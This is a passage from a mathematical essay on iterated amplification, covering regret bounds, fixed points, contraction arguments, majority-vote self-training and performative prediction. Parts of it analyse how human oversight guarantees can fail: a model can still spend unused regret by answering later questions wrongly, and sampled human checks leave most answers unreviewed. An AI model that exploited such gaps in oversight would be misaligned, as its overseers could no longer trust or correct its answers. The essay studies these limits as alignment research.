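The regret bound requires a loss, which H provides by answering a random sample of the subtasks with the help of the current model. Sampling saves effort, but if H checks 1% of the model's answers, the expected total regret is about 100 times the regret on the checked ones.

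Dai first doubted that such a bound could be useful, since the class of models the learner is compared with must be exponentially large. Christiano replied that the size of the class appears only inside a logarithm. In the standard bounds for learners that receive only the score of the answer they gave, regret is of order √(K × N × log M̂), where K is the number of possible answers and M̂ is the number of models in the class. For yes-or-no questions, a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models and a million rounds, this is about 37,000, or 3.7% of the rounds. K would be enormous for long written answers, but Christiano expected demonstrations to help, because H with copies of the model can show the learner a good answer, so the learner does not have to find one by trial and error.

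Dai's more serious objection concerned regret the learner has not yet used up. Suppose the bound allows a total regret of 2,000 and the model has accumulated only 1,000 by the end of training. It could then get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. Christiano accepted this. He said that if a task can be repeated, one would have to run it 1,001 times to be sure of a good result, which would probably still be a tiny part of the training. He did not think training could use up all the allowed regret, since that would require knowing the exact bound and finding every mistake the model could make.

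Repetition doesn't help once a model is in use and its answers matter immediately. Dai pointed out that the model could then incur the remaining regret when the kind of questions changes, and that human feedback might be far too slow for the speed at which AI systems work. The developers would have to wait for the feedback and fall behind competitors, or carry on without enough of it. Christiano agreed that this could happen, as with any machine learning system, though he noted that an unaligned system could get its new training data from the world itself. He hoped to break questions down until humans answer only very simple ones, which might not change much when the larger task does, or to remove humans from the process altogether. He put the chance of one or the other at more than 50%, assuming iterated amplification works at all. If neither was possible, he was not sure anything formal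 could be said.

Dai also observed that regret is relative to a class of models, while what matters is how well the model actually does. If no model in the class is good, a learner with no regret won't be good either. Christiano agreed that one has to argue separately that a good M exists. Part of this argument would come from testing in advance whether current methods can learn certain basic tasks that do not get harder as models improve. The other part is that if machine learning can produce a model that does something impactful, the subtasks needed to do the same thing safely should not be much harder to learn. This comparison suits his aim of making the method competitive with unaligned machine learning, but it is an assumption about H's subtasks and does not follow from regret theory.

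Since M is one model for the whole sequence, Christiano's argument needs only static regret, and the PPAD result does not apply. But the loss comes from H assisted by the current model, which weakens the comparison early in training. In the permutation example, when k = 64, H can only guess until the model has learned k = 32. A model that always gives the correct answer would agree with H's guess one time in 64, no more often than a model that also guesses. Low regret relative to X* therefore means little for hard questions until the model has learned the easier ones.

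### No-regret learners and stable mixtures

Even without sublinear dynamic regret, low static regret guarantees a form of stability. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove this for models that influence their own training data, with no restriction on how the models affect the data. If any deterministic algorithm with sublinear static regret runs for N rounds, picking one of its N models uniformly at random whenever a model is needed gives a mixture that is stable to within the static regret divided by N. This means that no fixed model would have a lower expected loss, by more than this amount, on the data that the mixture produces.

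The proof is short. The mixture's expected loss is the average over the N rounds, and the regret bound limits how much any fixed model could have improved on that average for the data that arrived. Each data point is sampled from the distribution that the current model produces, so the sampling errors have an expected value of zero. For one yes-or-no question with squared error, retraining on all the data collected so far gives a mixture that is stable to within about 0.001 after 10,000 rounds.

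The guarantee applies to the mixture, not to any single model in it. In an example that Farina and Perdomo use, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than 1/2 and 1 otherwise. No single model is stable, and retraining on only the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all outcomes so far, starting from 0, produces 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, ..., which approaches 1/2. Almost every model in this sequence is about 1/2 away from the outcome it brings about, so its squared error is near 1/4. No fixed prediction does better on outcomes that are half zeros and half ones, so the mixture is stable. In terms of amplification, the static regret per round goes to zero, but the one-round gap stays near 1/2, so the dynamic regret grows linearly.

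A random draw from the previous section's alternating "yes" and "no" models is not stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense, even though it gives the answer "yes" half the time both before and after amplification. Each model is wrong about H's answer every time, with a squared error of 1, while a model that always predicted 50% would have an error of only 1/4.

Developers also cannot, in general, merge a stable mixture into a single policy. Suppose H asks the model the same question twice and says "yes" if the two answers agree. H always says "yes" if the model always says "yes" or always says "no", but if a single policy gives each answer half the time, the two answers agree only half the time. The developers would have to keep the models separate and let H consult copies of just one of them for each question. Mixtures do avoid the hardness result, since Anagnostides and colleagues proved it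 for single stable models. However, the algorithms with known regret bounds need convex losses, and a neural network's training loss is not convex in its weights.

Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to data that depend on every model used so far. This would cover an H whose habits change after years of working with earlier models. The guarantee then applies to the sequence of models as it was actually used, and it need not hold for a mixture of those models that someone samples from afterwards.

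A stable model can also be a poor one. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with examples in which the stable models have the highest possible loss on the data they produce. In amplification, the human who forwards every question is an equally bad case.

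## Whether the process has a limit and reaches it

A guarantee relative to "the" fixed point assumes that amplification has exactly one and that training reaches it. Because the model is trained to imitate its own amplified version, Hubinger infers that training reaches this point. This is right if training converges, but for some ways of using the model's answers it never converges, and for others it converges to different fixed points depending on where it starts.

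### Existence

Suppose there are finitely many questions and answers, for example because their length is limited. A policy is then a finite list of probabilities, and the set of all policies is closed, bounded and convex (any blend of two policies is also a policy). If H asks at most a fixed number of subquestions and sees only sampled answers, T is also continuous. Brouwer proved that every continuous map from such a set to itself has a fixed point, so amplification has at least one under these conditions.

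For a single yes-or-no question, a graph can show that a fixed point exists. Let p be the probability that the model says "yes" and R(p) the probability that H says "yes" with the model's help. The curve R(p) can't be below the diagonal R(p) = p at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so if the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal at some point, which is a fixed point. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this argument to Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s to show that a public forecast can come true even though publishing it changes what people do.

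The argument needs randomised answers because, for the contrary human, who always says the opposite of what the model says, the only fixed point is a model that says "yes" half the time. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a closely parallel case, in which a program asks an oracle what the program itself will return and then returns the opposite. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that any definite reply from the oracle leads to a contradiction, and only a fair coin flip is consistent.

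The same device can help when T is not continuous. For example, there is no fixed point if H reads the model's exact probability of "yes" and says "no" when it is at least 50% and "yes" otherwise. A fixed point does exist if H instead asks an oracle whether the probability is above 50%, and the oracle may answer at random when it is exactly 50%.

Existence alone is a weak result. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) notes that Brouwer's theorem has mild conditions but gives neither uniqueness nor stability. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful fixed point, since the one for the contrary human is a coin toss. It applies to exact amplification, but in practice a training run follows each amplification. If that run responds abruptly to small changes in its data, the theorem does not cover the whole round.

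### Cycles, and training on a blend of rounds

Suppose that the model gives one definite answer to each question and that H always reacts the same way to the same subanswers. With q yes-or-no questions there are only 2^q possible policies, so the rounds must eventually return to an earlier policy and then repeat the same cycle. The cycle has length one in the permutation example, which makes it a fixed point, and length two for the contrary human.

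Longer cycles are easy to construct. Say H answers question A with the model's answer to B, answers B with its answer to C, and answers C with the opposite of its answer to A. A model that starts with "no" to all three questions goes through six different policies before it returns to the start. The two remaining policies alternate. None of the eight is a fixed point, so no amount of data or computing power would make exact training converge.

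Developers can remove such cycles by taking a share w of each round's training answers from H with the current model and the rest from the current model alone. For the contrary human, each round then multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2w. With w = 1/4 the distance halves each round, so the probability of "yes" goes from 0% to 25%, 37.5% and 43.75%. With w = 0.9 the probability swings from 0% to 90%, then to 18% and 75.6%, but it still approaches 50%. The six-policy cycle also disappears for any w strictly between 0 and 1. Developers can instead train on equal parts of H's answers from the last two rounds, which also converges for the contrary human.

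Blending does not change which policies are fixed points, because if X equals a blend of X and T(X), then X equals T(X). But blending takes longer to converge, because old mistakes stay in the training data. In the permutation task with w = 1/2, the model is right about k = 1 only 99.2% of the time after seven rounds, whereas with full updates it is always right after one. The share w may also have to be small. For the human who overreacts by a factor of three in the opposite direction, blending works only if w is below 1/2.

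### The majority of three copies

A different problem arises if H puts the same yes-or-no question to three copies of the model and repeats the majority answer. Let p be the probability that one copy is wrong. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, with probability p³. Amplification therefore turns an error rate of p into

3p² − 2p³.

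This leaves p unchanged at 0, 1/2 and 1. Successive rounds take an error rate of 40% to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10%, 3% and 0.2%, and an error rate of 60% to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90%, 97% and 99.8%. The process converges in both cases, to 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Blending only slows this down, because a model whose error rate starts on one side of 50% stays on that side.

More copies don't help a model that is usually wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that train on their own majority answers to questions without known solutions. With two possible answers, if a single sample is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, the majority of m samples is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mγ²). If a single sample is right with probability at most 1/2 − γ, the majority is right with probability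 at most e^(−2mγ²). With about 200 samples, a model that is right 60% of the time gets a wrong majority less than 2% of the time, and one that is right 40% of the time gets a wrong majority more than 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that one generally can't tell from the model's own samples which case applies, since a confident wrong majority looks just like a reliable one.

Training on majority votes behaves like this in practice. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three language models on 500 multiple-choice questions each, rewarding sampled answers that matched the most frequent one. They counted a question as decided once one option reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for up to 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions switched to another option.

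The early leader did not always win. Each step uses only a few sampled answers, often eight, so a close runner-up can overtake the leader by chance. In one simulated case with two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Questions also affect one another because they share the network's weights. When Hwang and colleagues trained 64 questions together, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when the questions did not share weights. The limit a model reaches on one question can therefore depend on the other questions in the training pool. Even so, a simulation that used only measurements taken before training predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes.

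No human contributes anything in these experiments. Suppose H works out the right answer independently with probability s and otherwise goes with the vote. An error rate of p then becomes (1 − s)(3p² − 2p³). If s is 5%, a model that starts with an error rate below about 56% ends up always right, and one that starts above that ends up wrong about 94% of the time. If s is more than 1/9, the only fixed point is an error rate of zero, and every starting point leads there. A fairly small contribution from H is therefore enough to remove the bad limit, but H has to contribute on the questions the model gets wrong, and an average across all questions would not show whether that happens.

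Distillation errors can also remove the dependence on the starting model, though with a worse result. John von Neumann studied the three-way vote as a way to build reliable computers from unreliable parts, and Sun (2025) works through the analysis in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*. If each vote's result then flips with probability ε, an error rate of p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³). With ε = 5%, the model settles at an error rate of about 6% or 94%, depending on where it started. Von Neumann and *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* (2018) both find a threshold of 1/6. If ε is larger, 50% is the only fixed point, so every model decays to guessing.

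### When the first generation decides

*Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (Yi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical model of repeated distillation with a similar threshold. Each generation of an AI model teaches the next whether to answer or refuse a request. Reliability, R, is the share of harmless requests that the AI model answers, and safety, S, is the share of hazardous requests that it refuses. The parameter γ measures how strongly the teacher's response pulls the student towards the same response.

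If every generation starts from an identical fresh student, the process has a single limit, which depends on the student's own tendencies and on γ but not on the first teacher. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the fresh student would answer 73% of harmless requests before any distillation, successive generations settle at about 84%, whether the first teacher answered all such requests or none.

The result changes if each student inherits its teacher's tendencies, weakened by a loss rate α. Yi and colleagues think of the loss as the effect of making the model smaller in each generation. The critical loss rate is tanh γ / (1 + tanh γ), or about 42% for γ = 0.9. Above this rate, R and S both decay to 1/2 and the models no longer distinguish harmless requests from hazardous ones. Below it, R ends high if it is above 1/2 in the first generation and low if it is below, and the same goes for S, which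 gives four stable end states.

With γ = 0.9 and a loss rate of 20%, "high" means more than 99.9%. If the first model answers 90% of harmless requests and refuses 45% of hazardous ones, its successors would come to answer nearly all requests, including the hazardous ones. If it instead refused 55% of hazardous requests, its successors would come to refuse nearly all hazardous requests.

These results come from a simple statistical model. Yi and colleagues compared its trade-off between reliability and safety with existing data on refusals, but they present the results about many generations as predictions for others to test. The model also has no amplification step, so no human corrects anything between generations. The closest match in iterated amplification would be behaviour that H doesn't correct, such as a habit of refusing that H never reviews. For such behaviour, it could matter a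 good deal whether developers train a new network each round or continue training the previous one.

### Questions that depend only on simpler questions

The process can have multiple limits only if there is some form of circularity. A question has depth 0 if H answers it without help. Otherwise, its depth is one more than that of the deepest subquestion H might ask. If every question has a finite depth and the greatest is D, exact training reaches a unique fixed point after at most D + 1 rounds, whatever the starting model. Answers at depth 0 stop changing after the first round because they don't depend on the model. Answers at depth 1 stop changing after the second because they depend only on answers at depth 0, and so on. The result also holds if H answers at random, but then the probabilities of the answers stop changing, rather than the answers themselves.

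*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses this kind of induction for a human who simulates a computer. The question describes the state of a computation. H carries out one step by hand and asks the model how the computation ends from the new state. Answers become correct first for states one step from the end, then for states two steps from the end, and so on. Each round adds only one step, but a computation with 100 bits of memory can take up to about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Training might therefore never get near the fixed point in practice, even though the fixed point is unique for every computation that halts. The halving method in the permutation example avoids this problem because each round doubles the number of steps covered.

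The proof also doesn't cover computations that never stop. If a computation returns to an earlier state, the question about that state eventually leads back to itself. "Accept" and "reject" are both consistent answers to it, and H's procedure doesn't determine which one to give.

The same issue came up in the discussion of *Humans Consulting HCH*. The commenter cousin_it objected that HCH is defined as a fixed point of a process that probably has many fixed points, some of them strange. One example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into repeating it. Another was an HCH irrationally convinced that God exists but that no one can communicate the proof. Each person in such an HCH believes the claim because the copies they consult believe it. Christiano agreed that if the questions are not well-founded, meaning that a chain of subquestions can go on forever, HCH is not uniquely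 defined even once H is fixed. He thought that if there is a bad solution, one has to rule it out and should not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reaches a similar view. In theory, there should be only one fixed point if every subquestion is a strict reduction of the original question. In practice, people may not always break questions down this way, and training stops at a finite depth, so there could be several fixed points, and the early models may determine which one the process reaches. An early model might also try to predict the end result of its own training. Its predictions would then help cause that result, much as a trusted forecast of falling share prices can set off a sell-off.

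Attaching a budget to each question rules out loops. A question with a budget of 10 may lead only to subquestions with budgets of 9 or less, and H must answer without help at 0. This makes every depth finite, so the limit is unique. The limit can still be bad, because H might pass the question down unchanged until the budget runs out and then guess. The model also has to learn to answer the same question differently for different budgets. The limit is also unique if amplification shrinks distances by a fixed factor. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses this condition for forecasts that influence events.

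### Starting from "no answer yet"

If loops remain, developers could try to choose a safe starting point. Suppose that the model can reply "no answer yet" and at first gives this reply to every question. Suppose also that if H reaches an answer while some subanswers are missing, H gives the same answer once they arrive. Say that one policy extends another if it keeps all of the other's answers and possibly adds some.

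X₁ extends X₀ because X₀ has no answers. Since H never retracts, H with X₁ keeps every answer that H gave with X₀, so X₂ extends X₁, and the same holds for each later round. If there are finitely many questions, each with a definite answer or none, the process reaches a fixed point after at most as many rounds as there are questions.

Let Y be any other fixed point. Y extends the blank policy X₀. Applying amplification to both shows that T(Y), which equals Y, extends X₁. Repeating this step shows that Y also extends X₂ and every later policy. The limit therefore contains only answers that all the fixed points share, so it is called the least fixed point.

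Suppose H accepts report A as reliable if the model accepts report B, and accepts B if the model accepts A. A model that accepts both is a fixed point, although neither report has outside support. A model trained from the blank policy never accepts either. Starting there would also prevent belief in a proof that no one can communicate, as long as each person holds that belief only because the others do. The contrary human causes no problem either, because H has no answer to contradict and the question stays blank.

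This is an application of standard theorems by Knaster, Tarski and Kleene, which others have also applied to language models. *XML Prompting as Grammar-Constrained Interaction* (2025) treats a round of human input, model draft and tool feedback as an operator on structured documents, and derives a least fixed point by assuming that the operator preserves the order on those documents. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to a system that reasons from some initial knowledge. Its fixed point contains exactly what the system can derive from that knowledge.

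The assumption that H never retracts an answer is hard to accept for real people. A reply to Christiano's post suggests that a person in HCH could report that they don't know how to make progress on a subproblem. The person who asked might then reach an answer another way, but change it when a later model solves the subproblem. Similarly, someone reviewing a design may call it safe because the model has found no flaw, then retract this when a better model finds one. More generally, iterated amplification is supposed to replace crude early answers with better ones, and every such improvement is a retraction. H could avoid this by withholding each answer until it is final, but then the model would learn nothing from rough estimates, and some questions might never be answered.

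The rule also excludes some useful feedback. A model that is right 60% of the time can reach the correct answer through repeated majority votes, but H has no majority answer to repeat if all three replies are blank.

Finally, the model has to leave a question blank whenever H does. A language model trained on a large body of text already has answers to many questions, including some answers that support each other. Even if developers first train it to reply "no answer yet", imperfect distillation may produce guesses. Suppose each round of distillation turns 1% of the remaining blanks into guesses, and H repeats whatever the model says on those questions. After 100 rounds, about 63% of the original blanks would have answers supported only by earlier copies of the model. To prevent this, developers would need to test the model on questions H left blank as well as those H answered.

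## When amplification is a contraction, and what that guarantees

Starting from blank answers avoids bad fixed points only if H never retracts an answer. If amplification is a contraction, the starting point doesn't matter, because there is only one fixed point and every start leads to it. Amplification is a contraction if there is a number L below 1 such that, for any two policies X and Y,

d(T(X), T(Y)) ≤ L × d(X, Y).

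For example, if L is 0.9 and two models are 0.5 apart on the question where they differ most, then H's answer to any question with one model is within 0.45 of H's answer with the other.

Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction of a complete metric space into itself has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. A space is complete if it contains the limit of every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another, which is true of the set of policies. If amplification had two fixed points, it would leave both in place but also multiply the distance between them by at most L, so that distance must be zero. Each round moves the model at most L times as far as the round before, so the total distance it can still travel is finite and shrinks towards zero. After n rounds of exact training, the distance to X* is at most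 Lⁿ times what it was at the start. With L = 0.9, this bound falls by a factor of ten every 22 rounds.

### Two error bounds

A contraction factor turns the one-round gap into a bound on the distance to X*. Going from X to X* by way of T(X) cannot be shorter than going directly, so

d(X, X*) ≤ d(X, T(X)) + d(T(X), X*) ≤ d(X, T(X)) + L × d(X, X*).

The last step uses the fact that X* equals T(X*). Rearranging gives

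d(X, X*) ≤ d(X, T(X)) / (1 − L).

This bound holds with equality in the earlier examples, where a human solves half or 1% of the questions and forwards the rest (L = 1/2 and L = 0.99, respectively). It does not depend on how X was trained, so it applies even to a model that never went through amplification.

The second bound covers training with distillation errors. If every round ends within ε of the amplified system, then

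d(Xₙ₊₁, X*) ≤ ε + L × d(Xₙ, X*),

and repeating this from the first round gives

d(Xₙ, X*) ≤ Lⁿ × d(X₀, X*) + ε / (1 − L).

With L = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. A model that starts as far as possible from X* is within about 0.41 of it after 10 rounds and within about 0.105 after 50. The model may keep changing after that, since the errors can differ from round to round, but it stays within that distance. This bound can't be improved in general. For example, suppose H answers 10% of questions correctly and forwards the rest, and distillation always turns another 1% of the answers into mistakes. An error rate of 10% then falls to 9% after amplification and returns to 10% after distillation.

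Old errors fade at the same rate as the initial distance. With L = 0.9, an error from ten rounds ago has about a third of its original effect. Developers could therefore put most of their distillation effort into the last 20 or so rounds.

Reinforcement learning has a similar but much worse bound, which Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, set out and then improved. It concerns an agent that values a reward γ times as much if it comes one step later. Approximate dynamic programming repeatedly updates an estimate of the future reward available from each state, and the exact update shrinks errors by a factor of γ. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the agent's total reward eventually falls short of the best possible by at most

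2γε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 this is 1.8, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. The estimates settle within 0.1 of the truth, as above, but the agent then chooses whichever action looks best by these estimates. Each choice can lose up to 2γ times 0.1, or 0.18, and over a long series of choices the discounted losses can add up to ten times that. The second factor is absent in amplification because the policy itself settles near X*. It could reappear if an agent used the model's answers to choose a long series of actions.

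Lesner and Scherrer show that the bound is exact for the standard algorithms, using an artificial problem in which each error falls where it does the most harm. Improving the bound therefore requires changing the algorithm. In their version, the agent cycles through its last few policies instead of using only the newest. With ten policies, the 1.8 falls to about 0.28.

### Counting the human's queries

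Whether T contracts depends on how H uses the model. We can get a simple bound from a coupling, which makes two policies share randomness. Suppose the two earlier policies, which answer 12 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 and otherwise answer 7, use the same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first policy answers 12 if the number is below 0.9, and the second if it is below 0.6. Each policy still gives its answers with the right probabilities, but the two disagree only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.9, which happens 30% of the time. Any two policies at distance δ on a question can share randomness in this way, so that their answers differ with probability δ.

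If H answers a question twice, once with X and once with Y, starting in the same frame of mind, H asks the same subquestions and draws the same conclusions until a subanswer differs. Each query has a chance of at most δ of producing the first difference, so if H makes N queries on average, the chance that any subanswer differs is at most Nδ. The final answers are identical unless a subanswer differs, so they also differ with probability at most Nδ. L is therefore at most the largest expected number of queries H makes on any question.

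Amplification is thus a contraction if H makes fewer than one query on average. If H answers 60% of the time without help and asks two subquestions otherwise, N is 0.8, so L is at most 0.8. But useful amplification usually involves more queries. H makes two in the permutation example. Christiano and colleagues report that each amplified answer in the 2018 experiments took between 3 and 10 calls to the model, and as many to the second model that imitated H.

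The size of HCH shows how restrictive the condition is. If each person consults fewer than N others on average, with N below 1, the expected number of people in the tree is at most 1 + N + N² + … = 1/(1 − N), which is five for N = 0.8 and ten for N = 0.9. The error bound ε/(1 − L) therefore allows one ε per person in the tree.

*A survey of max-type recursive distributional equations* (Aldous and Bandyopadhyay, 2005) studies random quantities that, like an answer in HCH, can be computed from independent copies of the same quantity. It uses a classical result about branching trees. If the number of subquestions has the same distribution everywhere in the tree and averages at most one, the tree is certain to be finite, unless the number is always exactly one. A finite tree has a unique solution, so an average of exactly one query still gives a unique solution outside that exception, even though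 the coupling argument gives only L ≤ 1. The exception is the human who forwards every question, for whom every policy is a fixed point.

The query count N is only an upper bound on L, because it assumes that a single different subanswer always changes H's conclusion. If a different subanswer changes it at most a share r of the time, L is at most rN. Suppose H makes five queries but ignores each subanswer with probability 90% and works it out by hand instead. Then r is 0.1 and L is at most 0.5, but H does nearly as much work as without a model. A check that takes less work is enough only if it has some chance of catching each possible mistake. If H never catches one particular wrong answer, two models that differ only in whether they give that answer can remain just as far apart after amplification.

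It is also not enough for each subanswer to have little influence on its own. When H takes a majority vote of 101 copies, each copy decides the outcome at most 8% of the time. But if every copy becomes slightly more likely to answer "yes", then near an even split the probability of a "yes" majority rises by about eight times as much as each copy's probability. With three copies, each decides the outcome at most half the time, so the factor is at most 1.5.

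Contraction is also a stricter condition than is needed to reach the correct answer. If H solves a share s of questions independently and follows the majority of three on the rest, T contracts when 1.5 × (1 − s) is below 1, so s must exceed 1/3. By the calculation in the previous section, a share above 1/9 is enough to lead every starting model to the correct answer.

### Giving less weight to deeper questions

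In the permutation example, T can almost double the plain distance, as the section on regret showed, but it is a contraction in a weighted distance. To compute the weighted distance between two models, we divide their distance for each k (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64) by k² and take the largest result. If two models are D apart by this measure, they differ by at most D for k = 1, 4D for k = 2 and 16D for k = 4. After amplification, they don't differ at all for k = 1. They differ by at most 2D for k = 2 and 8D for k = 4, and dividing by 4 and 16 respectively gives D/2 in both cases. The same bound holds for every larger k, so L is 1/2.

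A faster-growing divisor makes L smaller still. Dividing by 200 at each level instead of 4 gives L = 0.01. Czesław Bessaga proved in 1959 that if a map and each of its iterates have exactly one fixed point, then for any factor between 0 and 1, some complete metric makes the map a contraction with that factor. Showing that amplification contracts in some metric is therefore not very informative unless we also know what an error in that metric means for the questions people care about.

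For k = 64, the conversion is expensive. With a divisor of 4 per level, the general bound puts the settled model within ε/(1 − 1/2) = 2ε of X* in the weighted distance. Multiplying by 4,096 to return to the plain distance gives 8,192ε. Adding up the errors directly is much better. For k = 1, the only error is the distillation error ε. At each later level, H needs two subanswers from the level below, and distillation adds another ε, so the bound is ε plus twice the bound below:

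| k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from X* | ε | 3ε | 7ε | 15ε | 31ε | 63ε | 127ε |

Again, there is one ε for each of the 127 people in the HCH tree. If the finished model can look up σ(x) without error, the total for k = 64 falls to 63ε.

With ε = 0.01, the bound of 127ε is 1.27, which is uninformative because no distance can exceed 1. The earlier calculation with 1% blank answers gave an actual distance of 0.72. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 for k = 64, the developers would need a distillation error below 0.0008 at every level. The required error shrinks quickly as H makes more queries per question. With five levels of questions below the top one, the bound is 364ε if H makes three queries per question and 111,111ε if H makes ten.

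Christiano and colleagues saw this loss in their experiments. At each depth, H's imitator, with the model's help, was slightly less accurate than the model was one level down, because it needed several correct subanswers. The model in turn was less accurate than the system it was copying. These losses were small enough for training to succeed at depths up to five.

All of these bounds also require ε to bound the error on every question, while training mostly controls the average error. Lesner and Scherrer discuss the same difficulty in reinforcement learning. Their bound for average errors contains extra constants, which are large if the agent can reach states that the training data rarely cover. In amplification, the equivalent is a subquestion that H asks much more often than it appears in the training pool.

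Having more easy questions in the pool can make the average distance from X* converge. Suppose the pool contains three times as many questions for k = 1 as for k = 2, three times as many for k = 2 as for k = 4, and so on. Each error can cause two errors one level up, where questions are a third as common, so amplification shrinks the average distance to at most 2/3 of what it was. If the average distillation error is ε, the average distance settles at no more than 3ε. The guarantee is weaker for the hardest questions, because only one question in 1,093 has k = 64 and in principle nearly all of the error could fall on those.

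### Repeated retraining on data that the model influences

Amplification changes the answers that H gives, but a model can also change the data it learns from through its effects on the world. *Performative Prediction* contains a convergence theorem for this case, which arises, for example, when a bank repeatedly retrains a credit model on applicants who adjust their finances in response to the previous version. The theorem uses three numbers. The sensitivity s is how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least total probability times distance needed to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. The curvature γ (not a discount factor here) measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum.

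Retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sβ/γ. If s is below γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model by Banach's theorem. If the model is a single number θ that predicts an outcome, and the loss is squared error, β and γ are both 2, so retraining converges if raising the prediction by one unit moves the outcome by less than one unit.

The sharp curvature matters as much as the low sensitivity. Suppose the model chooses θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = sθ, and the loss is y × θ. If θ starts at 0.5, y is positive, so the model minimizes its loss by choosing −1. That makes y negative, so the model switches to 1, and it then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small s is. Something similar could happen in amplification if developers trained the model to give H's most common answer instead of matching H's frequencies. Say H answers "yes"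 51% of the time when the model says "no" and 49% of the time when it says "yes". A model trained to match frequencies converges quickly to 50%, with a contraction factor of 0.02, but one trained to copy the most common answer alternates between "yes" and "no" forever.

With a finite sample in each round, the theorem requires a sensitivity below half of γ/β, and training only reaches a neighbourhood of the stable model. The number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. For ten-dimensional data, halving the neighbourhood's radius would take about 1,000 times as many samples.

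A stable model may not be the optimal one, which has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data it produces. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a stable model is usually easier to find and much easier to recognise. To check that a model is stable, one can retrain it on its own data and see whether it changes, but proving that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data that each would produce. The one-round gap is likewise easier to check than the distance to X*.

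In one example from *Performative Prediction*, a person's chance of a positive outcome rises slightly when the model predicts one. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts 75%, which matches the resulting rate. The model with the lowest loss predicts 83%, but the resulting rate is only 77%. Its loss is lower because the higher prediction moves the rate further from 50%, which makes outcomes less random. Ordinary retraining does not reward moving the rate, because each round treats the data as given.

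*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses the case where a share α of the training data is independent of the model. The contraction factor then falls to (1 − α)sβ/γ, so the sensitivity s only has to be below γ/((1 − α)β). If half the data are independent, this limit doubles. For amplification, the independent data could be questions with answers that people have already verified.

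This helps most if the outside data stay the same. If they drift, the stable model moves too, and Lee and Zrnic's regret bound grows with the total distance it moves. Lee and Zrnic tested this in simulations based on the credit records of 30,000 people, in which some people changed their financial details to get a better score. A larger share of outside data reduced regret when those data came from a fixed distribution and increased it when the distribution changed at random every round.

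### Anchoring to a fixed reference

Developers can also create a contraction by mixing the answers of a fixed reference policy R into the training data of every round. R could be a trusted older model or the model before the first round. If S(X) is what the model would otherwise learn from, the anchored target is

A(X) = αR + (1 − α)S(X).

Mixing in the current model, as in the previous section, does not change the fixed points, but mixing in a fixed reference generally does. A guarantee for anchored training therefore applies to the fixed point of A, which may be less capable than X*.

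Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Recursive Meta-Distillation*, study the simplest case, in which each generation of a model learns from a mixture of the original teacher, with weight α, and the previous generation. There is no amplification, so S(X) is X. The contraction factor is 1 − α, and the teacher is the only fixed point. With α = 0.1, each generation is at least 10% closer to the teacher than the last, if training is exact. Without the teacher in the mixture, they argue, errors accumulate in proportion to the number of generations. This is the worst case, since errors in different directions can cancel, but nothing in the process corrects the errors that remain.

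Flouro and Chadwick conclude that the model settles within ε/α of the teacher when training is inexact. They measure distance by the KL divergence, which is the expected extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct. Their argument adds the divergence from the teacher to the target and the divergence from the target to the student. This step requires the triangle inequality, which the KL divergence does not satisfy. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 50% and the previous student gives it 5.6%. With α = 0.1, the target probability is 10%. If the new student gives "yes" a probability of only 0.1%, its divergence from the target is about 0.53 bits. By their formula, its divergence from the teacher should be at most about 1.54 bits, but it is 3.98 bits.

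The result does hold for total variation distance, where the proof takes only a few lines. For any two policies P and Q,

d(αR + (1 − α)P, αR + (1 − α)Q) = (1 − α) × d(P, Q),

because the reference contributes the same probabilities to both mixtures and cancels out. Suppose that S stretches distances by at most a factor M, and that (1 − α)M is below 1. Then A is a contraction, and Banach's theorem gives it a unique fixed point, X*ₐ. If each trained model is within ε of its target, the triangle inequality gives

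d(Xₙ₊₁, X*ₐ) ≤ ε + (1 − α)M × d(Xₙ, X*ₐ),

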